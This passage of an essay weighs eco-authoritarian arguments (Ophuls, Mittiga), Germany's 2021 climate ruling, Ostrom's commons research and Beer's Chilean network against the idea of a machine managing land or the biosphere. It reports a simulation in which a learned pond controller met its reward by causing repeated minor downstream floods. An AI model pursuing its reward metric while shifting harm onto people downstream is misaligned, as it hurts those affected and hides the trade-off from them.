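In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described herders who share a pasture. A herder who adds a cow keeps all its milk but bears only part of the damage to the grass, so everyone keeps adding cows until the pasture is bare. The political scientist William Ophuls concluded in "Leviathan or Oblivion?" (1973) that people can't solve such problems by cooperating and need a government with great powers to coerce them. He later compared a crowded planet to a ship in dangerous waters, whose passengers should leave the steering to the few who know how to do it. The economist Robert Heilbroner, in *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), disliked authoritarian rule but doubted that democracies could get people to make the sacrifices ahead.

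Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, makes a more careful version of the argument. A government has foundational legitimacy if it can keep its citizens safe, now and in the future, which includes making sure they have food, water and shelter. It has contingent legitimacy if it uses its power in ways they find acceptable. Today most people think this requires elections and individual rights, but in other centuries people cared more about a ruler's ancestry or religion. In normal times a government can have both kinds of legitimacy. When it can't, Mittiga puts safety first, because people have to survive before they can live well. His precedents for this include Abraham Lincoln's suspension of constitutional rights during the American Civil War and the limits on movement and assembly during the Covid-19 pandemic.

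Climate change could become an emergency of this kind. Mittiga suggests that governments might then restrict meat, censor climate denial, take over or close companies, and overturn referendums against carbon taxes. He presents this as a warning to act early, not as a recommendation. He also proposes three conditions for such measures, adapted from writing on just war and political violence: no other means would work fast enough, the measures have a reasonable chance of success, and they go no further than the crisis requires.

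These conditions would justify far less than full control. A manager that took over every sluice during a flood might meet all three. But to forbid rye on the north slope, it would have to show that growing rye there endangered people's lives and that no milder measure would work. Mittiga's point about living well shows only that people need some safety before they can enjoy anything else, not that they should always prefer more safety to more freedom. For example, villagers may reasonably go on swimming in a lake even if one of them drowns there every few years.

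One part of Mittiga's theory could justify more control. He thinks a government already lacks foundational legitimacy if it is so vulnerable that it could fail to protect people at any time. Because some threat always lies ahead, a manager could use this argument to keep its powers indefinitely. But a valley that relied on one machine for its food, water and weather would be very vulnerable too, so the same reasoning counts against giving everything to a single manager.

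### Whether emergency powers end, and whether they protect nature

Emergency powers often outlast the emergency. Roman dictators served at most six months until Sulla took the office without a time limit and Julius Caesar took it for life. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than forty years later. Mittiga grants that governments can invent or prolong emergencies, and he recommends clear standards for when an emergency begins and ends. He thinks the Chilean government had no legitimate claim to emergency powers during the 2019 protests, because its own police and soldiers were the main threat to the public.

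A manager of the biosphere would be harder to remove from office than a Roman dictator. Roman fields still grew grain after a dictator left, but if the living world no longer regulated itself, as Lovelock feared, the manager's control would have created a permanent emergency in which the biosphere could not do without a manager.

Authoritarian states don't reliably protect nature either. From the 1960s Soviet planners diverted two rivers to irrigate cotton, and the Aral Sea, once among the world's largest lakes, lost most of its water. The fishermen who depended on it had no effective way to object. *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change?* (2024) notes that authoritarian countries produce a growing share of global emissions, but this is weak evidence about their form of government, since several have been industrialising quickly. Mittiga points out that some authoritarian countries lead in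 making solar panels and batteries, while nearly all rich democracies have failed to respond adequately to climate change. He also cites some evidence that democracies do better when they deliberate more.

ZNetwork's *Eco Authoritarianism or Real Upgraded Democracy* replies to Mittiga that Western states have failed on climate because they aren't democratic enough. This is hard to test, because no large state has tried the radical renewal of democracy that the reply calls for. Anyone defending the claim also has to explain why voters have rejected some climate measures, such as a proposed carbon tax in a Washington State referendum.

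A machine wouldn't fear rivals or need to reward friends as a dictator does, so we can't be sure how it would behave from the record of human autocrats. But the Aral Sea shrank because planners valued cotton more than the lake, and a machine with the same priorities might have drained it faster.

### Planning for the sake of freedom

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has treated ecological limits as a way to protect freedom, whereas Ophuls and Heilbroner expected such limits to take it away. In its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021*, the court ruled unanimously on complaints that people in Germany, Bangladesh and Nepal, some of them children, had brought about the country's 2019 climate law. The law required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 percent from 1990 levels by 2030 and set yearly emissions limits until then. It left the government to set the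 later limits in 2025.

An official advisory council had estimated that Germany could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onward if the world was to have a 67 percent chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C. The law allowed about 7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2030. Carbon dioxide makes up about 88 percent of German emissions, so roughly 6.2 billion tonnes of the budget would be used up by then. The remaining half a billion tonnes would barely last another year at the rate the judges expected for 2031.

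A small emissions budget leaves little time to change. If emissions fall to zero in a straight line, they average half their starting rate, so the budget lasts twice as long as it would at the present rate. A country with ten years' worth left at that rate has twenty years to replace its cars, boilers and steelworks, while a country with one year's worth left has two years.

Almost everything people do causes some emissions, so such a sudden stop would restrict nearly every kind of freedom. The judges held that fundamental rights are "intertemporal guarantees of freedom", which protect people from a law that lets one generation use up most of the budget and leaves the next to make most of the cuts. The law had already made future restrictions more likely, and nobody knows how to remove carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale. The judges gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to set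 out how emissions would fall after 2030.

The judges rejected the rest of the complaints. They did not find the 2030 target unconstitutional, because the size of the budget was too uncertain. They also denied that climate protection automatically overrides other constitutional interests, though they said its weight increases as warming gets worse. They said the German state has "neither the capacity nor the sole responsibility" for providing every technology and social change that the transition needs, and that its job is to set limits early enough for other people to work out how to live within them. They warned, as Hayek might have, that fixing the path too soon could waste possible developments.

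The judges also insisted that the legislature itself set the emission amounts, or at least the criteria for them. The 2019 law let the government set later amounts by decree with parliament's approval, and they thought this bypassed the public debate that goes with making a law. The villagers' manager, which sets its quotas without that debate, would fail this test.

The Federal Constitutional Court's reasoning could one day support harsh measures, because the judges accepted that even severe losses of freedom may become justified if warming continues. Their argument therefore resembles Mittiga's warning that people who value freedom should accept moderate limits now to avoid much tighter ones later. The court's argument also protects only some people's freedom. The complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal could not rely on it, because future German restrictions would not apply to them. Two environmental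 associations that wanted to act as "advocates of nature" could not bring a complaint either, whereas in Ecuador anyone may ask the authorities to enforce nature's rights.

### Limits on total use and control of each use

Greipl and Hugo recount in *Fünf Jahre Klima-Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* that Germany responded to the court's climate ruling within months. It raised its emissions reduction target for 2030 to 65 percent, added a target of 88 percent for 2040, and moved the deadline for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. These targets bind the whole country but leave open who drives, what they drive, and what anyone eats.

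Ashby's measure of variety helps show how much more choice such a limit can leave than a complete plan. Suppose ten farmers each choose one of four crops. Their choices can combine in 4^10, or 1,048,576, ways, which is 20 bits of variety. A limit on water that ruled out 99 percent of these combinations would leave more than 10,000, or about 13 bits. A plan that assigned every farmer a crop would leave one combination, or zero bits. The measure doesn't account for how much the lost options mattered. A limit so tight that only one combination satisfies it also restricts people as much as a plan would.

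Germany has since argued about how detailed its limits should be. The 2019 law set separate limits for sectors such as transport, buildings and energy. In 2024 parliament dropped the binding sector targets and kept the total. Greipl and Hugo explain that progress in the energy sector can now make up for transport, where emissions have stagnated. The country now has more freedom to choose where to cut, but critics reply that reaching neutrality requires progress in every sector. Five environmental groups and more than 54,000 individuals took the change to the constitutional court. In their joint statement on Presseportal, *Umweltverbände kritisieren Stellungnahme zu Klima-Verfassungsbeschwerden*, the groups say that the government considers the change constitutional but that its expert council on the environment thinks the targets are now harder to meet.

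BUND, one of the five groups, announced another complaint in November 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimaschützer klagen in Karlsruhe gegen schwarz-rote Politik*. Among other things, BUND objects to a law that lets people keep installing oil and gas boilers, which could still be burning fuel in the 2050s. The government says it is keeping its targets. Letting people choose their boilers gives them more freedom today, but if the limit on total emissions holds, some may later have to scrap working boilers. The looser rule protects freedom overall only if people start switching before the limit forces them to.

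Limits also differ in how much surveillance they require. Officials can cap fossil fuel by metering mines, ports and pipelines, without monitoring individual households. A separate quota for each household would need a meter in every home, and whoever read the meters would learn a great deal about how people live.

### A machine that keeps places wild

A machine could also manage land to keep people from controlling it. In *Designing Autonomy*, Cantrell, Martin and Ellis (2017) ask whether a learning system could sustain the autonomy of nonhuman processes at chosen sites without direct human intervention. They define this imaginary system, which they call a "wildness creator", as one that strengthens nonhuman influences "while countering all forms of human influence" (quoted in Inhabiting the Anthropocene's 2017 commentary, also titled *Designing Autonomy*). The system would have sensors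 and machines in the landscape and would learn by itself which strategies worked best.

Zona-M's *Automatic Wildness Creators?* (2020) reproduces some details of the system, which would cancel human noise, block artificial light, and remove litter and pollutants. People could visit, but the place would appear to run without human influence. The three designers were partly joking. Yong reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that they neither recommend building a wildness creator nor claim that anyone ever could on a meaningful scale.

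Their motive resembles the argument from liberty. Ellis told Yong that people who try to maintain natural places tend to "over-curate" them until everything matches what some human culture considers important. His example was Queensland's starfish-killing robots, which target a native species. A machine that devised its own rules might do better, much as AlphaGo found moves in the board game Go that no human would have made.

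Go, however, has an agreed definition of winning. The commentary by Inhabiting the Anthropocene makes a similar comparison with a driverless car, whose destination and rules are clear. A wildness creator has no such clear goal or rules. Someone would have to decide whether it may cull a species that begins to crowd out the rest, and whether it should protect rare species, keep common ones plentiful or preserve a particular mixture. The machine might find methods that no ranger would think of, but people would still have chosen its goals.

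In their reply, *“New Wilderness” Requires Algorithmic Transparency*, Galaz and Mouazen (2017) pointed out that choosing among conservation goals always involves values, and they want the algorithms to be open to inspection. Otherwise, the people around a reserve could mistake somebody's preference for a technical necessity.

In *Cultivated Wildness*, Zhang and Cantrell (2023) describe a simulation in which a program learned to run two storm ponds modelled on part of the drainage system in Norfolk, Virginia. Its trainers rewarded it for preventing flooding overall and for keeping the ponds at a set depth. After rain, it repeatedly opened and closed the valves a little. This kept the ponds at their target depth but caused minor floods downstream, whose total volume stayed below a threshold. Zhang and Cantrell welcome managing how often floods happen as well as how large they are. A family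 downstream might prefer one large flood to twenty small ones, and would want to know how the trainers had weighted the two in the reward.

Publishing the goal and a record of the machine's actions would help that family. Explaining why a learned strategy works is harder, and for Zhang and Cantrell it may defeat the purpose. They describe places made by such machines as wild because humans have no model for understanding them. Even if the villagers could read the reasons for all the manager's decisions, Pettit would still say that the manager dominated them if they couldn't stop it.

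### Whether a place kept wild by a machine is wild

Wildness in Zhang and Cantrell's sense differs from independence. A machine could keep a marsh in a state that no human understood and still determine the position of every reed. People would find such a marsh mysterious, but it would be no more independent than the ponds in Norfolk.

How far a machine controls a marsh depends partly on where it works. If it stays at the edge, filtering fertiliser from the stream and shading the nearest street lamps, it has no target for the frogs and leaves their future undecided, much as a fence or a good sewage works does. If it goes into the marsh and culls herons whenever frogs become scarce, it has a target and controls the marsh to that extent.

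A machine that counters human influence can end up holding the marsh to a target without anyone noticing. The target is its estimate of what the marsh would have been like without people. To undo the effects of global warming, the machine would have to estimate how warm the marsh would have been and cool it to that temperature. If hunters had wiped out the beavers, it would have to decide whether to bring them back. Taken literally, an instruction to counter all human influence would also require the machine to remove itself, because people built it.

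A reader of the commentary compared the wildness creator to Elysium, the garden in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's novel *Julie* (1761). It looks like a wilderness, but Julie has rerouted a stream and chosen the plants. When a visitor admires it as untouched, she tells him that nature did everything under her direction. He can enjoy the garden either way, but it is not very wild by Hettinger and Throop's standard, because Julie controlled how it developed.

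Living things might also escape the machine's control. The commentary suggests that species would evolve in response to it, and that some might manipulate it into improving their surroundings. Plants have done this to farmers. Rye probably began as a weed in wheat fields, where people pulled up the plants that looked least like wheat, so the survivors came to resemble the crop. A weed that looked like a rare orchid to the machine's cameras could thrive in the same way. Someone who values evolution might welcome this, but a manager with fixed targets would correct the mistake.

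Eric Higgs, who studies ecology and philosophy, told Yong that conservation succeeds only when people feel invested in the land, and that the wildness creator prevents this. His point is about results, but villagers who had cleared a marsh of rubbish would also have coped with a problem themselves. In the McHarg Center's *Anthropocene*, Ellis asks whether people could re-engineer the human world instead, so that wild places survive without continuing intervention. For instance, they might build darker streets and cleaner farms and leave the marsh alone.

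People could also set land aside unmanaged. According to Climate & Capitalism's *Half Earth* (2018), American preservationists have advocated giving half of North America to wilderness since at least 1992, and Pendergrass and Vettese want to combine something similar with a planned economy. Arias (2024), in *The abandonment of the ideal of wilderness*, describes rewilding as an attempt to restore spontaneous order in places that already mix nature and culture, so the land need not start out untouched. Leaving land unmanaged still requires power over people, because someone has to draw and enforce the boundary, and governments have often evicted the inhabitants of new parks.

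### Ostrom and Beer on dividing control

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom doubted that shared resources need a single ruler. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she answered Ophuls and Heilbroner with a simple model of two herders.

| | The other herder restrains himself | The other herder overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| She restrains herself | 10 | −1 |
| She overgrazes | 11 | 0 |

Suppose two herders share a pasture, and each makes 1 more in profit by overgrazing, whatever the other does. Both overgraze and earn nothing, although they could have had 10 each by holding back. An agency that always fined overgrazers 2 would make restraint more profitable. But suppose the agency judges each herder correctly only with probability *y*, and otherwise fines the innocent or lets off the guilty. Restraint then lowers a herder's expected fine from 2*y* to 2(1 − *y*), a saving of 4*y* − 2. This is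 more than the 1 gained by overgrazing only if *y* is greater than 0.75, so an agency that is right 70 percent of the time would fine herders without stopping the overgrazing.

A machine with good sensors would probably do better than 75 percent, so this part of Ostrom's reply is weaker against it, but her evidence from real communities is just as strong. In the 1970s, fishermen at Alanya in Turkey listed the good fishing spots, drew lots for them each September and then moved one spot along every day. Everyone got a turn at the best spots, and because each man wanted his, the fishermen did most of the policing themselves. Ostrom found similar success in Swiss pastures and Japanese forests.

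Ostrom also found failures, including other Turkish fisheries. Lasting arrangements tended to have clear boundaries, rules that suited the place and that users could change, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small. For larger resources she recommended many decision-making bodies at several levels, so that a valley council might divide the water while a river authority settled disputes between valleys. Climate change is a much harder case than a fishery, because billions of people share one atmosphere and nobody can stop others from using it. Ostrom thought cities and countries should act without waiting for a global agreement, though she knew some would leave the effort to others.

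Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, wanted to use computers to leave decisions with the people closest to a problem. In 1971 Chile's socialist government asked him to help coordinate the industries it was nationalising. His team connected factories to Santiago by telex, and software checked their figures for unusual changes. A warning went to the factory first and moved up a level only if the factory hadn't solved the problem within an agreed time. During a strike by truck owners in October 1972, officials used the telex network to direct the trucks that were still running. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

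In *Designing Freedom*, his 1973 radio lectures, Beer used Ashby's law of requisite variety to explain why large institutions fit everyone into a few categories. He feared that computers would help them do this more thoroughly, and he wanted ordinary people to have that computing power instead. He also argued that a system can't hold together if its parts are completely free, and that, given the system's purpose, one can work out how much freedom they can have, though Hayek would have asked who chooses that purpose.

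Beer's rule about warnings offers protection because it makes the centre wait. But officials who controlled the software could remove the wait. A new method also changes a factory's figures, so it may set off the same alarm as a breakdown. If the valley used such a network, the farmer's first field of rye would probably look like a failed wheat crop. The network would protect her freedom only if people higher up were willing not to intervene when they couldn't explain a figure.

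### Comparing the designs

The losses described in premise 2 suggest four questions to ask of each design.

| Design | Do people's efforts still change results? | Can unplanned change continue? | Can those affected contest and stop the manager? | What remains outside its control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | Only where the manager allows it | No | No | Nothing |
| A legal limit on total use | Yes, within the limit | Yes, within the limit | Citizens can, through elections and courts | How people use their share |
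| Yudkowsky's stable rules | Yes, if choices lead to different results | Yes | Not necessarily | Individual cases |
| A wildness creator | Hardly at all inside the reserve | Yes, if it works only at the edge | Only if people can switch it off | Everything beyond the reserve |
| Beer's network | Yes, until a problem moves up | Partly, since new methods set off alarms | Only if the centre obeys its own rules | Whatever it doesn't measure |
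| Ostrom's many centres | Yes | Yes | Yes, where users make the rules | Whatever no group has taken charge of |
| Unmanaged land | Not on the land itself | Yes, for wild species | Neighbours may be able to contest the boundary | Everything inside the boundary |

No design does well on every question for both people and wild nature. Ostrom's fishermen govern themselves, but they could agree to fish out a bay. Unmanaged land protects wild processes but gives nobody a living. But the designs can be combined. A valley could have a legal limit on water use, councils that divide the water, a marsh that nobody manages and a machine that gives advice, though these parts would sometimes work against one another.

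These alternatives also change what a defender of full control has to prove. Suppose that if everyone takes as much water as they like, drought has a 20 percent chance of killing most of the valley's people within a century. Under a firm limit the chance is 4 percent, and under full control it is 1 percent, not counting disasters that the manager causes. Full control is then 19 points safer than no rules but only 3 points safer than the limit. If the manager had more than about a 3 percent chance of causing such a disaster itself, the limit would be safer than full control and would also leave people freer.

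If the limit instead lowered the risk only to 15 percent, a manager very unlikely to fail would save so many lives on average that refusing it for the sake of rye would be hard to justify. Nobody has reliable figures for a valley, let alone the Earth. Some dangers, such as a new crop disease that spreads within days, might also be too fast for councils to handle, though the power to quarantine fields would probably be enough to deal with such a disease.

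Even villagers who had good reason to accept full control could prepare for its end. They could store seed, keep some people farming by hand, and let one tributary flood and dry out on its own. Every few years, one district could go a season without the manager while its neighbours kept grain ready in case the harvest failed. The villagers could learn from a poor harvest which skills they had to recover, while a good one would give them reason to ask why the manager was still running that district.
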